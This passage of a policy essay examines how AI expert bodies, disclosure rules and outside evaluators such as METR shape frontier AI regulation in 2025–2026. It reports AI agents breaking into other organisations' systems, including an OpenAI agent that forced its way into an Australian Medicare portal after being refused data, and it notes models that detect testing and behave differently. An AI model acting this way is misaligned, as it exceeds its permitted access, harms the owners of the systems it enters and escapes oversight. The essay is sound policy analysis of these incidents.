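In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) questions Bengio's overlapping roles. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, citing its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research funding program that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but argues that nobody has shown who oversees the roles in combination.

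### Speeches and summits, but few rules

Neither body has yet clearly influenced a binding law or treaty. The UN panel's report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, but the Dialogue can't regulate anything. Before the next one, in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance.

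At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's declaration was more limited, urging more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

The next day he told the UN Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to agree on baselines for frontier systems and ways to evaluate their risks. But the first danger he described was AI on the battlefield, which the panel may not study.

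Guterres will also not be in office to see the framework through. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. A new secretary-general could keep pursuing the proposal but would still need the cooperation of the United States. The country has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and it objected when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members.

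## National and European expert bodies and their influence on AI law

An expert body can easily look more influential than it is. Suppose a committee makes 20 recommendations, 12 of which ministers had already announced, and the government carries out those 12 and three more. The committee can claim a success rate of 75%, but it may have changed the government's mind only three times. A stricter test of influence has three conditions:

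1. The body made the recommendation.
2. The recommendation was not already government policy.
3. The government then adopted it.

The test still overstates experts' influence when a government would have acted anyway, and understates it when experts talk ministers out of a bad law in private. It also does not measure the quality of the advice. But it allows a rough comparison of four very different designs: a temporary working group in California, a permanent panel in the European Union, a British institute that tests AI models itself, and a series of American advisory boards.

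### California's working group

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Among leading AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security."

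Newsom then convened a working group to advise on what should replace the bill. Its leaders were Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was among them. Li was not neutral, since she had opposed the bill and had founded an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had also campaigned against it.

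California's frontier AI working group published a draft report in March 2025 and, after taking public comments, a final version on June 17 (Inside Global Tech, *California frontier AI working group issues final report on frontier model regulation*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers principles for legislators and takes no position on any particular bill. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the report's approach as "trust but verify."

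Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill under way. SB 53 began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both from the vetoed bill. In July, about three weeks after the final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and said he was following the working group. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

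| What the report supported | In SB 53 before the group's draft? | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for employees who work on safety |
| Publication of safety practices | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Regular updates to the law's thresholds | No | Yes, a state department must propose changes each year |
| Assessment by outside experts | No | Only in part, since developers must disclose whether they use them |
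| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No | No |
| Avoiding thresholds based on general features of a company | No | No, the strictest duties depend on annual revenue |

Three of the seven recommendations pass the test. Whistleblower protection does not, because it was in the bill before the group published anything. Outside assessment narrowly fails. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

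Even the three successes were not all new ideas. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's usual 15 days. The legislature passed that bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The working group's main achievement was probably to give him a version he was willing to sign. Wiener also had an obvious reason to credit the governor's own experts, regardless of who first proposed the provisions.

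The group may have influenced the law as much by what it left out as by what it recommended. Its report did not revive the vetoed bill's general duty to prevent catastrophes, and neither did SB 53. Supporters of the stronger bill could reasonably complain that Newsom had chosen advisers likely to prefer a weaker one. But elected politicians wrote and signed the law, and voters could hold them responsible for it.

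### The EU's scientific panel

California's group disbanded after it reported. The European Union has a permanent body, the scientific panel of independent experts, which helps enforce the AI Act of 2024. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025 and appointed 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

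*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing members of the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects members for their expertise, for renewable two-year terms. If enough suitable people apply, the panel must include one to three members from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Members can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest.

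These rules are stricter than the UN panel's on both points, but they allow the same people to advise several bodies. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 11 members from outside the region, including Bengio, who also leads the two international efforts and advises Britain's AI Security Institute.

The panel's most important power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a particular model. It works as follows:

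1. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. They must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's criteria for a model with "systemic risk." The Act presumes the latter if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.
3. They write down the relevant facts and their reasons, and name the developer's point of contact.
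4. A majority of all members, which is 31 of the 60, must approve the alert.
5. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start only once it has a complete alert.
6. If it decides to act, it informs a board of representatives from the member states. It can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Three panel members advise it on these measures.
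7. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office has to answer an alert but doesn't have to agree with it. *Article 90*, the European Commission's reproduction of the relevant part of the Act, provides that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The implementing regulation doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it has closed one. This keeps the decision with officials who are indirectly accountable to elected governments and the European Parliament, but it also makes it easy for them to dismiss a warning quietly.

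Panel members can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if only a third of them, or 20 people, support the request. The AI Office can refuse but must give reasons. If 25 members thought a model dangerous and 35 did not, the 25 could ask for documents but could not issue an alert. A panel divided like the specialists in Field's survey might therefore never issue an alert about loss of control. Requiring a majority reduces false alarms but makes the panel more likely to miss real dangers.

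The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alerts. An alert could have stayed secret, since the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish. But the panel had existed for less than six months and was still deciding what to work on first.

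The panel has had a small effect on enforcement. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The panel held a special meeting about such incidents on October 9 and then contributed questions. The European Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

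By the three-part test, this counts as influence over how a request is worded, not over whether it is sent. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the panel at the October 9 meeting that the first requests had already gone out. The panel has had no influence on the AI Act, which the EU adopted two years before appointing the panel's members.

The panel's warnings will also be useful only to the extent that the AI Office can act on them. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The unit can ask for fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it is too small to investigate many serious alerts at once.

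### Britain's government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, produces its own evidence by testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. It has more than 100 technical staff and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. That is a large budget for a public body of this kind, but much less than a frontier developer spends on a single generation of models.

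Funding affects what the institute can find. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power testers use, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Testers who stop early may report that a model can't do something it would have done with more computing power. Legislators who rely on the institute therefore influence its findings when they set its budget, even if they never comment on its methods.

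The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Yet in September 2026 a committee of MPs was still asking whether safety testing before release should be compulsory, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

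The UK AI Security Institute is only partly independent of AI developers. They don't pay its staff, which answers one of Karpf's objections to evaluators inside companies. But several of its leaders used to work for developers: its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led research at AI companies. They know what to test, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions. The government also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they also agreed a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services, Jennings-Trace reports in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

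The three-part test is a poor fit for the institute, which mostly publishes test results rather than proposals for laws. Britain has no general statute on frontier models, so the institute has had little legislation to influence. It has had more effect on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing weaknesses that the institute found in their safeguards. It can also advise the government directly, because Leung is the prime minister's adviser on AI. Such private advice could be very influential, but outsiders cannot check whether ministers follow it.

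### American advisory boards

The United States has had several advisory boards on AI since 2022. Congress called for the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a 2020 law, and the first members, drawn from companies, universities and civil society groups, took their seats in 2022. The first annual report contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions, according to the committee's own account of its work (NAIAC, 2024).

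Many of these proposals fail the second condition of the test. For example, the committee recommended wider use of a federal framework for managing AI risk, which the government had already published, and progress towards a national computing service for researchers, for which another official group had already written a plan. The committee's call for stronger AI leadership within government is a better candidate. In October 2023, a few months after the report, President Biden ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and President Trump's administration has kept these posts. Others had asked for similar changes, so the committee can claim only part of the credit.

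The committee itself has fared less well. On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, it approved a report with ten priorities for him, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI committee offers recommendations for Trump*. In July its official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no upcoming meetings. An administration can stop convening the committee even though a president can't repeal the law that created it.

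The Department of Homeland Security set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, without such a law, to advise on the use of AI in power grids, water systems and other essential services. The board's 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and elected officials. That November the department published voluntary guidelines it had developed with the board. In 2025 it disbanded the board and at least seven other advisory groups after Trump ordered officials to identify unnecessary ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

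According to The Fulcrum, American advisory committees normally expire after two years unless the government renews them, so an administration can often end one by doing nothing. One democratic argument for this is that voters who choose a new government may also want it to have new advisers. But it also gives advisers who want to stay a reason to tell each government what it wants to hear.

Congress has also relied on its own members. A bipartisan House task force made 89 recommendations in December 2024, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of them align with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. One example it gives is expanding researchers' access to computing power. But the government had been running a pilot program for this since January 2024, so the match shows agreement between the parties rather than the task force's influence on the plan.

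Advice to the president now comes largely from White House officials and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump re-established the council in January 2025 and made David Sacks, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, one of its chairs. A president needs advisers he trusts, but under this leadership the council can't show Congress or the public that its advice is independent of the president's policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, still tests models.

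### Which features went with influence?

| | Independence | Power | After a change of government | Influence on law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's working group | Governor chose its leaders | None | Had finished its work | Three recommendations adopted |
| EU scientific panel | No members employed by AI providers; Commission appoints and renews them | Can force the AI Office to make a decision, but not to act | Not yet tested | None so far |
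| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry; some leaders came from developers | Can test models that developers share | Survived in 2024 | Little visible; more on companies |
| US advisory boards | Homeland Security's board included heads of AI companies | None | One closed, one without scheduled meetings | Little; possibly the chief AI officers |

More independent bodies did not have more influence on law. California's group had the clearest effect, although Governor Newsom had picked its leaders and one of them had opposed the previous bill, SB 1047. That may even have helped, because Newsom was more likely to accept limits on AI from people who shared his doubts about that bill. The EU panel has much better safeguards against conflicts of interest but has not yet had an effect on law. Six months is too short a time to conclude much from this, particularly as the panel's job is to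 help enforce a law rather than write one.

Timing mattered more than formal power. California's group couldn't compel anyone to act, but it reported while a bill was before the legislature, to a governor who had already promised to work on a replacement for an earlier bill he had vetoed. The American boards made proposals to governments that had made no specific commitments. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. For instance, Democrats controlled both California's legislature and the governor's office, which made compromise much easier than it would have been in Washington.

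A legal basis did not ensure survival. The British institute has none but survived a change of ruling party, while the American committee has one but had no meetings scheduled six months after a new president took office. This may be because the institute can find out whether a new model is dangerous, which is harder for a minister to give up than a committee's reports. The American safety institute also tests models, and it too survived a change of government, though under a new name.

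Governments could copy the most useful part of California's experience by committing themselves before the experts report. A legislature might require ministers to respond to each recommendation within a fixed time and publish their reasons for rejecting any of them. Elected politicians would still decide, but they could no longer ignore advice unnoticed. The EU could start by requiring the AI Office to explain publicly, without revealing trade secrets, why it has closed a qualified alert.

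## What regulators can know without the developers' help

A government can learn some things about frontier AI on its own. Its staff can test released models, read published research and estimate a company's computing power from the size of its data centers. But expert vetoes, legal limits on risk and citizens' assemblies all need facts that only developers have. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have information that outsiders lack, including the contents of their training data, the results of their own tests and the safety problems their staff ran into, and they keep much of it to themselves. For catastrophic risk, the most important gaps are:

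- what unreleased models can do;
- how a company uses its own models, for example to design their successors;
- which safety tests a model failed, and what staff changed before it passed;
- incidents, including some that the victims have not noticed.

Data on unreleased models can be enough to change an assessment of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks data on Anthropic's internal models rule out that argument.

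### When silence counts as bad news

In theory, developers might reveal all this even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a company may disclose even bad news if everyone assumes the worst about whatever it withholds.

Suppose a regulator imposes stricter rules on developers whose models it believes are more dangerous. It knows only that each model is equally likely to have a 1%, 3% or 8% chance of causing a disaster. Three developers, one at each level, have tested their models. They can publish or withhold the results, but they can't fake them.

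1. If nobody publishes, the regulator assumes the average, 4%, for each model. The low-risk developer can do better by proving that its figure is 1%, so it publishes.
2. The regulator then reasons that a silent developer must be at 3% or 8%, and assumes 5.5%. The medium-risk developer now does better by publishing too.
3. Only a developer at 8% would still be silent, so the regulator assumes 8%, and the high-risk developer gains nothing by withholding its result.

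Economists call this *unraveling*. It happens only if outsiders know that the results exist and publishing them places little or no burden on the developer. Neither condition generally holds for frontier AI.

### Why staying silent can pay

A developer can pretend it never ran a test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews a line of research, begun by Ronald Dye in 1985, in which unraveling fails because outsiders don't know how much evidence a company has and the company can't prove it has none. In the example, suppose that only half of developers at each level of risk have tested their models.

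| Developers who publish their results | Risk the regulator infers from silence if all have results | If only half have results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Low-risk | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Low-risk and medium-risk | 8% | 5% |

The high-risk developer now stays silent because publishing would make it look like an 8% risk. If it stays silent, it looks like a 5% risk, because it can be mistaken for a developer that never tested its model.

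Developers can also have honest reasons not to publish test results, which may teach criminals how to misuse a model or show rivals how to build a better one. Suppose publishing would hurt a developer as much as appearing 3.5 percentage points riskier. Even the low-risk developer would then stay silent, because publishing its 1% risk would hurt it as much as appearing to have a 4.5% risk, which is worse than the 4% the regulator assumes for silent developers. No developer would publish, so the regulator could not infer anything about a developer's risk from its silence.

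Outsiders seldom know how much a company would lose by disclosing information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models companies that know what they would lose or gain from disclosure when outsiders do not, and finds that this uncertainty can lead companies to disclose unfavorable news systematically. An AI company that publishes alarming findings about its own models may therefore still be withholding others.

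*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that unraveling can also fail when a policymaker has only a few options. If a regulator could only allow or block a model, and blocked those with a risk above 5%, it would allow all three silent developers' models because it would assume each had a 4% risk. The low-risk developer would have no reason to publish, and the 8% model would go on sale.

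People tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran experiments in which one player could show or hide a piece of information and another had to guess it. Players showed good news and hid bad news, and many of the guessers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Voters get little such feedback about AI. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) adds that developers can choose what to include in their voluntary "model cards," which describe a model and its test results, so even a long model card may leave out an important test.

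### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Developers can avoid some of these problems by showing confidential evidence to an outsider who publishes only conclusions. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. Such a speedup matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

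METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 people and reviewed data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

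METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

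Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could state that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

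Anthropic's reason is serious. If its data showed which methods speed up research most, publishing the data could make the race faster, which its chief executive says he wants to prevent. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart. They have to trust METR's judgment and trust that it saw enough, although it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

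### What the August risk report left out

The arrangement did reveal something the public could not have found out alone. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

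The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

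In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR could make both criticisms because Anthropic let it review the company's work and publish the results. A developer that refused outside review would have avoided the embarrassment, so companies that are voluntarily more open may be at a disadvantage.

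### A parliamentary committee asks to see the evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the redacted material was too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

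Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. He granted there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that this did not justify keeping it from a committee whose job is to scrutinize AI.

Byrne's distinction is a good one because the danger of helping rivals depends on who reads the evidence, and a few MPs under a duty of confidence are unlikely to build a competing model. Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak and that MPs would struggle to interpret the data. Having specialists at the UK AI Security Institute read it for the committee would largely answer both concerns. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would leave the company no choice.

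### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the data mean. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides of the dispute.

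OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

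Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have shared something OpenAI had a right to protect while doing his job as he understood it. Outsiders can't judge without seeing what he told METR, which may be confidential. But even if OpenAI's decision was justified, employees who aren't sure exactly what they may share now have a reason to tell evaluators less. Clear written rules would help, as would legal protection for those who follow them. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or to certain people within their company, but it does not expressly protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

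### How long news of a breach took to reach Canberra

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

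Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
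| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It then emailed the government at an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but most of the 92 days passed before it was told anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

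After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the British House of Commons' science committee asked the AI minister which rules required companies to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, letter of September 4, 2026).

### Disclosure laws, audits and inspections

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines usually start when the developer learns of an incident, so in a case like Australia's they can shorten only the delay after that point. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to send its email by August 15, at least 26 days sooner, but the breach could still have gone unreported for up to 57 days.

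| Approach | What it requires or provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Covers few kinds of incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Developers still have to find the incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Reports on the riskiest models to the AI Office; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies choose whether to sign |
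| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Audits may come long after a model is in use |
| Evaluators inside companies | Access to staff and unreleased models | The company can redact findings or end the access |
| Testing by the state | First-hand results | Often needs the developer's cooperation before release |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft or loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted. If it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, but not the Australian agency that needed to repair its portal. Requiring developers to notify anyone whose systems their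 agents enter would be a simple improvement.

SB 53 addresses one of the main gaps by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But a summary would not have settled the dispute over Anthropic's August report, which was itself a summary of the company's evidence. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare a company's public claims with its private records, as METR did, and the company can't refuse an audit that the law requires.

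Evaluators inside companies are likely to see more than a yearly auditor, and sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions address some of Karpf's worries about evaluators' independence, but only a law could stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

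Disclosure also has limits that no law can remove. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including one for a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. That tool is a fairly simple statistical model, so forcing its maker to publish the method would let outsiders check it. Some frontier models can detect testing and behave differently during it, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training records does not solve this. The paper's ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost offers the pattern in them only as a hypothesis. But the Medicare case supports part of it, since OpenAI could not report a breach it had not yet discovered.

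### Boeing and the regulator that delegated

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's own experts. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf, because it has too few staff and the manufacturers know their designs better. From 2009, Boeing could choose these employees itself, under the FAA's supervision.

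Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House transportation committee's staff reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

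Missing information was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. By then the regulator knew the danger was serious, yet it accepted a risk that passengers knew nothing about.

In some ways AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was. The FAA could legally demand Boeing's data and refuse to certify the plane, so it could take back the work it had delegated. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees do the agency's work. Most governments have no comparable powers over frontier AI, and few have staff who could replace the developers' own testers. Aviation regulators could also learn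 from two crashes before the danger grew, whereas losing control of AI might leave no time to correct mistakes. METR's staff did have an important advantage over Boeing's certifiers, because they did not work for the company they were assessing.

### What dependence means for experts and voters

An expert council with a veto over AI projects would have the same knowledge gaps as an elected legislature. The people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer, so giving power to the best informed would mean giving it to employees whose pay depends on the model's success. An independent council could have better judgment than legislators, but that judgment would be of little use unless the council had legal powers to obtain evidence and run its own tests.

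Secrecy would also make the council's authority harder to defend. If its members read everything in confidence and then blocked a project, citizens would have to accept the decision without knowing the main reasons for it. Estlund argues that reasonable people can doubt an expert's claim to rule, and they would have more reason to doubt it if they couldn't see the evidence.

Elected politicians may set a limit on risk and never learn that a developer has exceeded it. Voters can't punish a government for ignoring near misses that nobody reports. But members of parliament can demand documents in public. Australians know the timeline of the Medicare breach because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, although it appeared five months after the breach.

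Legislators can also discourage silence without understanding the models, by requiring the regulator to treat any missing test result as the worst plausible one. In the example with three developers, a silent company would count as an 8% risk, so claiming never to have run the test would no longer help. A developer that really hadn't tested its model would have good reason to do so, since it could expect a result of 4% on average. Companies could show trade secrets to the regulator in confidence, which would make commercial sensitivity a weaker excuse for withholding results.

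American regulators require manufacturers of riskier medical devices to provide evidence of safety before selling them. Rost rates this system's accountability as strong, and notes that regulators can recall products afterwards. A similar rule for AI would be hard on small developers that couldn't afford the tests, and the regulator would still miss any danger the tests failed to detect.

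## Whether democratic deliberation is too slow for AI risk

Even a legislature that could see all of a developer's evidence might take too long to act on it. Some people therefore want governments to have *emergency authority*, the power to act at once, outside ordinary legislative procedure, on the ground that delay is dangerous. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The abilities of AI models change within months.
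2. Major laws take years.
3. Some harms from AI would be irreversible and could happen before a law was ready.
4. Someone must therefore be able to act before the legislature does.

The third premise resembles the UN panel's warning that evidence may come too late. The EU's AI Act illustrates the first two.

| Date | The AI Act | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 (June 2020) |
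| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| December 2027 | The first duties for high-risk systems begin | Not yet known |

The last of these dates was originally August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The slow process also had a benefit, because legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal had none, so a quicker law would have missed the systems that now cause the most concern.

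Legislatures can sometimes pass laws within days. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it. Whether that would be quick enough for AI depends on when the harm would come. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in each year of use, spread evenly over time. If the government halts it after three days, the chance of a disaster before then is about 0.1%. After 60 days it is 1.7%, and after five years 41%. Most of the benefit comes from acting within weeks instead of years, which a determined legislature can do. But 1.7% may be too high if the disaster is bad enough, and some dangers are greatest in the first few days, for example when a model could copy itself to other computers.

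The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. Someone may need to act first, but that doesn't give them the final say.

### Emergencies and legitimacy

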